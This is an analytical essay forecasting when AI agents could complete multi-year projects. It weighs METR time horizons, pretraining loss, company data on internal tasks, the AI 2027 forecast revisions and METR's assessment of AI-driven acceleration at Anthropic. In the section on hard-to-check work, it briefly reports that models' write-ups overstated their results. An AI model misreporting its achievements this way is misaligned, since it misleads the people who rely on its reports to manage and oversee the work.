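METR's measurements don't yet distinguish between these possibilities. The doubling time gets shorter when METR counts only newer models, falling to 89 days for models released since 2024. Superexponential growth would produce this pattern, but a single jump to a faster pace around 2024 would produce a similar one. After a single jump, the doubling time should stop falling. The pace of four months per doubling between February and September 2026 fits a single jump better, but it comes from only two data points, and the first is too uncertain to settle the question.

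### The case for a slowdown

The most obvious cause for a jump in 2024 is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for getting tasks right. Companies began using much more of it that year to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress sped up at about that time on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that training hadn't focused on such conditions, which would fit with reinforcement learning having caused the gains on the other three measures.

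If so, some of the recent pace may be temporary. A company that uses little reinforcement learning can increase it many times over at modest cost, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, further growth depends on getting more computing power. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that this period of rapid growth in reinforcement learning would end soon and move the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

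That now looks too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached about 6.6 hours by September 2026, but METR estimates about 40 hours. This puts agents roughly 18 months ahead of the old trend, although METR changed some of its tasks in the meantime. The commenter may still be right that the boost is temporary.

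nostalgebraist (2024) makes a related argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts begun that year. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If the later change were a new acceleration on top of the earlier one, OpenAI should have sped up again. nostalgebraist suspects instead that each company got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, at different times. By contrast, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

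Agents could still become capable of multi-year projects by the end of 2030 if the trend slowed. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that. It would reach nearly 500 hours by the end of 2027, one work-year around March 2029, and three work-years around February 2030. The dates would move well into the 2030s only if the slowdown came sooner or was more severe, or if the forecast used a much higher reliability threshold.

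### What OpenAI's training record adds

Time horizons are a noisy way to detect a recent change of pace, but AI companies have another measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. During pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

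On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding advances in AI, and that companies could use it to set shared safety limits.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these results for METR, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's follow-up work,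 gives a range of four to ten times.

The ratio is so large partly because loss changed so little in the earlier period, which makes it weaker evidence that AI progress has sped up than it first appears. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The time horizon METR measured grew enormously over the same period, so loss clearly did not capture most of what made agents better at long tasks.

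Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gap, since pretraining loss is measured before it begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's models and publishes the company's loss curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, and the two companies measured loss on different data.

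The sharp fall in loss may also reflect a backlog of improvements that OpenAI applied at once. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, almost exactly when the METR line bends, OpenAI released a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements and used computing power it had been unable to exploit, so the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. Ord has also raised the possibility that the bend is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

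If the bend did reflect a general acceleration, it should also appear in what finished models can do, but so far it doesn't. Techkoll reports that a METR note of 5 December found no matching change in Epoch AI's capabilities index or METR's own. One possible explanation, according to the note, is that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of thought. Benchmark scores can rise because of that skill while loss stays flat, as happened before 2026, or loss can fall while scores stay flat. I think the indices deserve more weight than the loss record for projecting time horizons, because they measure models after all their training, as METR's tasks do.

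The record is more useful for estimating the effect of a stall in pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable models that had the same pretraining loss but came out at different times. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that this result may not apply to the leading closed models. If it did, and time horizons slowed by the same proportion, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.3 months to about eight, and agents would reach one-year projects in the second half of 2030 instead of September 2028.

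## Do the benchmark trends hold for real work?

AI agents do much worse on the work that AI companies' own researchers give them than METR's results would suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR put the 50% time horizon of the company's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. If agents improve as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, they will be able to do one-year projects about a year and a half to two years later than METR's results suggest. If they improve more slowly on real work, the delay could be far longer, and there are only a few months of data on whether they do.

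### What OpenAI and Google measured

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. It counts how many tasks from the researchers' normal work the agents finished without anyone stepping in. The figures for longer tasks appear in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's news summary of the report.

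| Human time for the task | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

In the report's 6 September edition, OpenAI explained how it got such figures, and the November edition presumably uses much the same method. An AI system reads the researchers' sessions with agents and classifies each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain and sorts the rest by an estimate of how long a human would take, whereas METR times people on most of its shorter tasks. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

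The trend is also harder to interpret because the researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI points out that success rates could rise because the agents got better or because researchers learned which tasks to give them. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, so the October tasks may have been harder than the March ones even at the same length.

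In the months up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention from a person, so counting only unaided successes makes a big difference. This helps to explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, whereas the November figures show how often agents succeed without human help.

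Google's findings are similar in direction. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end. Agents are automating some of the work, but humans remain involved. The Gemini 4 Argon model card also includes data on how Google's agents perform on internal tasks.

### How Naam arrives at a factor of 33

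Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses both companies' data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do. Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early predictions about cheap solar power, had already argued against rapid AI self-improvement in September. Earlier critics had called METR's tasks unrealistic, for instance in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, but they had little company data to compare them with.

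The first of the argument's three steps is to convert a company's success rates into an 80% time horizon. OpenAI's two October figures allow a rough estimate, assuming the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. METR's S-shaped curve, drawn through the success rates of 46% and 35% at those lengths, crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's own estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

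Naam then estimates time horizons for the same models from benchmarks. METR had published no new measurements for months until the day before his post, so he takes each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and converts it into the METR time horizon expected for that score.

Finally, he calculates that the benchmark-based 80% horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work (about 6.6 hours versus 0.2) and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

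Naam also gives larger ratios, but the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare like with like. The horizon on AI 2027's curve is 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. About a factor of three comes from the curve being higher than the benchmark results, so the difference between tests and real work explains only the rest. His largest ratios, 133 and 177, compare the best model available anywhere on 1 September, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, to the agents that OpenAI and Google were using.

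OpenAI agrees that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America, the company reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check.

### Do the replies to Naam hold up?

Naam lists three objections from readers, one of which is that ECI might be the wrong measure to start from. METR's November update allows a direct check. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is 5.6 times shorter, as it was for an earlier leading model, then its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. Naam's ratio implies 6.6 hours, so the choice of index doesn't seem to matter much here.

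Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That would matter for forecasts, but it wouldn't by itself close the gap between benchmarks and real work. Suppose the 26.7-hour estimate belongs to an Anthropic model that is four times better than OpenAI's on real tasks. Its real-work horizon would be about 48 minutes, and its benchmark horizon would still be about 33 times as long. To close the gap, Anthropic's agents would have to be much better at real work than their benchmark scores suggest.

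There is little public evidence on whether the benchmark trends hold for real work. Anthropic estimates that in August its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The figure measures how much work people hand over, so it can't be converted into a time horizon. METR has seen more evidence, but says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's.

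The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that nobody can reproduce, or to run an experiment without the access it needs. No agent could succeed, but the attempt still counts as a failure. METR's collection has much less of this problem because people have completed most of its tasks.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%. Their 80% horizon on those tasks would be 34 minutes instead of 16, which would halve Naam's ratio. If the share were 30%, the horizon would be about 80 minutes and the ratio would fall to about 7. It seems unlikely that 30% of every type of task was impossible, since agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks.

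Different ways of estimating human time could explain more of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, which METR's contractors did not, a task that OpenAI counts as two hours might count as six on METR's scale. That factor of three, together with 15% of tasks being impossible, would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 5 and 6.

Horizons as short as 9 or 12 minutes are also hard to measure precisely, because they fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. If the same is true of tasks at OpenAI, a slight change in the agents' success rate could move their 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. The gap is real, but 33 is probably too high, and the right figure is uncertain by a factor of several.

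### Is the dispute about the level or the growth rate?

Naam disputes both. He says agents start from a much lower level on real work, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

A level lower by a factor of 33 means a delay of about five doublings, or about 22 months if each doubling takes 4.3 months and nearly three years if each takes 7. If the true ratio is closer to 6, the delay is about 11 months at the faster pace.

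A lower growth rate matters much more, because it adds to the delay with every remaining doubling. OpenAI's figures for March and October give some idea of the rate, if the same S-shaped curve fits the two success rates for each month.

| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
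| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 1.1 to 3.5 hours | 4 months | 17 to 34 minutes | 7 months |

Progress on real work looks about as fast as on METR's tasks when measured by the 50% horizon, but several times slower when measured by the 80% horizon, which fits Naam's claim. But a fixed share of impossible tasks would produce the same pattern. As agents improve, their success rate levels off near the maximum possible, so the 80% horizon barely moves even though they are getting better at the possible tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the estimated doubling time for the 80% horizon falls from 19 months to 7.

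These figures are rough. Two success rates are just enough to determine a curve, so no data are left to check it, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the two-hour tasks that the calculation starts from. Researchers' choices about what to delegate may also have changed the trend. The next table shows when agents could complete one-year projects under different assumptions.

| Starting point, autumn 2026 | Chance of success | Doubling time | One-year projects |
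| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, 40 hours | 50% | 4.3 months | September 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 2.2 hours | 50% | 4.3 months | spring 2030 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 2.2 hours | 50% | 5 months | end of 2030 |
| METR's tasks, about 7 hours | 80% | 4.3 months | August 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 12 minutes | 80% | 4.3 months | mid-2031 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 12 minutes | 80% | 7 months | mid-2034 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 12 minutes | 80% | 19 months | about 2047 |

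Someone who accepts Naam's point about the level but not the growth rate would move the dates back by about two years. If they also accept the point about growth, they could reasonably expect no multi-year agents until the 2040s. The evidence for the lower level is much better, since it comes from two companies and OpenAI agrees about the direction. The claim about growth depends on a few months of data and on using 80% instead of 50%.

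### Work that is hard to check

Growth could plausibly be slower on some kinds of real work because reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the main open question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

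METR included some tasks of this kind in its November update. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are still improving at this sort of work, however. METR rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear METR's bar without its staff wanting to use it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgement, so forecasters have to guess whether it will improve as fast as coding.

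In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested something closer to original research. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether they could have invented it.

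The models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. This does little harm on a short task with an automatic check, because the check gives the true result. But in a project lasting years, later work builds on earlier reports, and a manager who relied on those reports might not find out for months that a key result was wrong.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human work that was not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the researchers who had done the original work graded both papers and rejected them. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, and the study came out of CRUX, a Princeton project whose agents had earlier built an app and got it into Apple's App Store.

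The original researchers were well placed to grade the papers because few people know the question better. But they might be hard on a paper that took a different approach from their own, and two papers are a very small sample. Arvind Narayanan, whose group ran the study, says it shows limitations in AI's creativity and judgement, but he thinks AI could overcome them in the near future.

### Large projects with a supervisor

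Agents have nevertheless completed some very large projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude converted Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. A programmer converting 500 lines a day, which is an optimistic guess, would need more than four years to do the same job.

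By size, this was a multi-year project, but people had made the hardest decisions before Claude started. They had decided what Bun should do, and the old program showed in detail how the new one should behave. An agent could convert a piece, compare it with the original and try again if they differed. Someone also had to decide that the rewrite was worth doing, choose the language, and judge when the result was good enough to use. The engineer had to make at least the last of these decisions, and was there to step in if Claude went wrong.

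Post-training, the stage that turns a newly trained model into a useful product, seems to suit agents for similar reasons. It uses mostly known methods, and benchmark scores quickly show whether they are working. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol independently post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. In Epoch AI's test, Sol achieved only 15% of the human gain. That test also gave the models a score to aim for, but they had to come up with the method themselves.

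Narayanan thinks people can hand AI any task they understand well enough to write down, but he expects them to keep the work of deciding what the tasks are and how they fit together. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He therefore doubts that automating every individual task would cause a sudden jump in progress.

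Evidence from inside the AI companies gives this view mixed support. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement. When OpenAI asked them about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those could still be the decisions that matter most.

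### What else a multi-year project requires

The most obvious extra demand of real projects is choosing goals. METR's tasks come with instructions, while someone running a three-year project must repeatedly decide what to do next and what to abandon. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. The agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

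Feedback is also much slower. An agent fixing a bug can run the tests within minutes. If a project's main design decisions take three months to prove right or wrong, its leader gets only about twelve results in three years. That is far too few to learn by trial and error, so the leader has to learn a lot from each one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of this ability in July, based on repeated play of a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. The ability would matter less for a project like the Bun port, where feedback on each converted piece comes almost at once.

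Requirements can also change over three years, because a customer wants something different, a law changes, or a competitor makes the product pointless. METR's tasks keep the same instructions and scoring from start to finish. In some of the interventions in OpenAI's data, researchers may have been changing their minds rather than correcting mistakes. An agent working alone would have to notice such changes itself, or know when to ask.

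The leader of a long project also has to find out what colleagues know but haven't written down, settle disagreements and persuade someone to keep paying for the work. None of this gets reliably harder as the time a task takes a person rises from 40 hours to 2,000, so a time horizon can't show when agents will be able to do it. Agents might complete a one-year software port without help but still need a person to run a one-year project that involves several departments.

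## Why did the AI 2027 authors move their dates back and then forward?

The AI Futures Project moved its dates back in December 2025, when its new forecasting model predicted that AI would speed up research less over the next few years than previously forecast. It moved them forward in 2026, at first because coding agents were improving faster than it had expected. The largest move came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI could take over AI research during 2027. But the estimate covers only one company, which kept most of the key evidence out of the public report.

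### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power a company uses to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and its new methods need only a third as much to get the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), a podcast of narrated posts, outlines three stages in the December 2025 version of the forecast. AI first automates coding, then research taste. An intelligence explosion follows, in which better AIs do better research and so produce still better AIs.

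To estimate when the first stage will arrive, the forecasters have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. They originally guessed the 80% time horizon that AC would require and extended METR's trend until it reached that length. When Kokotajlo cut that guess from three years to one, he removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast. At four months per doubling, this alone brings AC forward by about six months, without any change in what AI systems can do.

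Kokotajlo's date also depended on doublings getting faster. In February 2026 the best 80% time horizon was about one hour, 11 doublings short of a work-year. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would reach a work-year in October 2029, more than a year after his April median of mid-2028 for AC.

Because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, the AI Futures Project added a method in August based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

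number of doublings = log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, guessed that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20, and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives AC in May 2028. The table shows how much the date changes with other numbers that the August post mentions.

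| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |

The uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study of developers. METR thinks its study underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

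The survey has problems too. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from comparing it with a survey seven months earlier, in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25, and adjusting for Mythos Preview being unusually good. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question behind the later figure and say how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had relied on a different survey about the use of its models, and METR (2026) concluded in May that this survey's results were little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

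A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to AC. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they admit in the post that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

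In the second stage, the forecasters place AI on the range of human research taste, measured in standard deviations. Their median guesses in August were that AI's taste improves by 2.3 to 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the ordinary pace. They also guessed that the best researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's.

The third stage depends on two opposing effects. More capable AIs do more research, but good ideas become harder to find and experiments still need computing power. Progress speeds up only if each improvement adds more research effort than it takes to find the next one. In August the forecasters also took into account that a better training method does nothing until a company trains an AI model with it, which made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely in their forecast.

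### The revisions

Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors. The team kept the story in 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
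| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | Time horizon trend, with Lifland adding time for unknown problems |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up from AI before AC |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster time horizon trend; strong new coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added; small changes in other assumptions |
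| 10 November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. METR's revised task collection had shown a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. The forecasters also gave some weight to the popularity of coding agents and to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that research would be automated even sooner.

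The forecasters disagree widely about how slow progress might be, which their medians don't show. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029. His version of the model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because it seemed overconfident.

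In August, the forecasters also changed what their dates mean. Until then, they had been unclear about whether they were allowing for governments or companies slowing AI down. Since then, they have based their dates on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

The November revision is larger than it looks in the table, because Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone than AC. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland hadn't expected even AC until January 2030, so his date for SAR must have moved by more than two years in under three months.

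### How far behind the scenario is reality?

The dates moved back partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

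In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 65% it would take until December 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated from the 65% pace that coding would be automated in mid-2028 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2030.

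The 65% is an average of very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the scenario's published graph, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model.

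The overall grade is only a rough guide, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would also have given 75% in February. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of that shortfall to a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The research speed-up was the prediction that mattered most for an intelligence explosion, and until November it was among the furthest behind.

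### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment made AI's contribution look much larger. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, including for unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and let it use their models for free.

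The main public evidence that progress has sped up is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

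The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the scores understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Outsiders can't easily check the acceleration, because much of the evidence for it comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The internal models released to Anthropic's staff since then make that explanation harder to believe.

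METR then guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. The public can't judge most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed information that it told METR could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

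Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. The public version of its August risk report said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

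Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that its progress data fit two separate trends well, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period includes both kinds of model, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. A full switch to reasoning models could therefore explain part of the later speed-up. METR's readers haven't seen the internal data that METR saw, which might settle the question.

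### Why a factor of 1.7 is so large

METR estimated that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. From these estimates, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). In AI 2027, AI reaches that speedup in about April 2027, so real progress would be five months ahead of the scenario, after previously being behind it.

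The result is uncertain because both estimates are. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, the factor is about 1.3 if progress is only 1.4 times as fast and 2.6 if it is three times as fast.

Making staff 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference in two steps.

Effective compute grows because researchers make AI methods more efficient and because companies buy more chips. Suppose better methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast without buying chips any faster, a company must improve its methods 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast as before.

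Better methods also depend on computing power as well as labour, because researchers need to test their ideas. In a simple model where the two inputs matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't change, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up.

| | Research labour | Improvement of methods | Overall progress |
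| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | 4 to 6 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

Keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that AI may now have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

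Other evidence suggests a large speed-up but does not establish one of that size. Kwa (2026) calculated in July that researchers had become more than twice as productive, based on the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge each day. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct test. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task that suits AI well, because a timer can score it. Everyone had AI help, so the pilot didn't measure the speed-up over working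 without AI. Going from no help to a tenfold uplift would take about four successive improvements of that size.

Cotra's calculation leaves open whether compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

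The formula Tadepalli uses, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, shows roughly why:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

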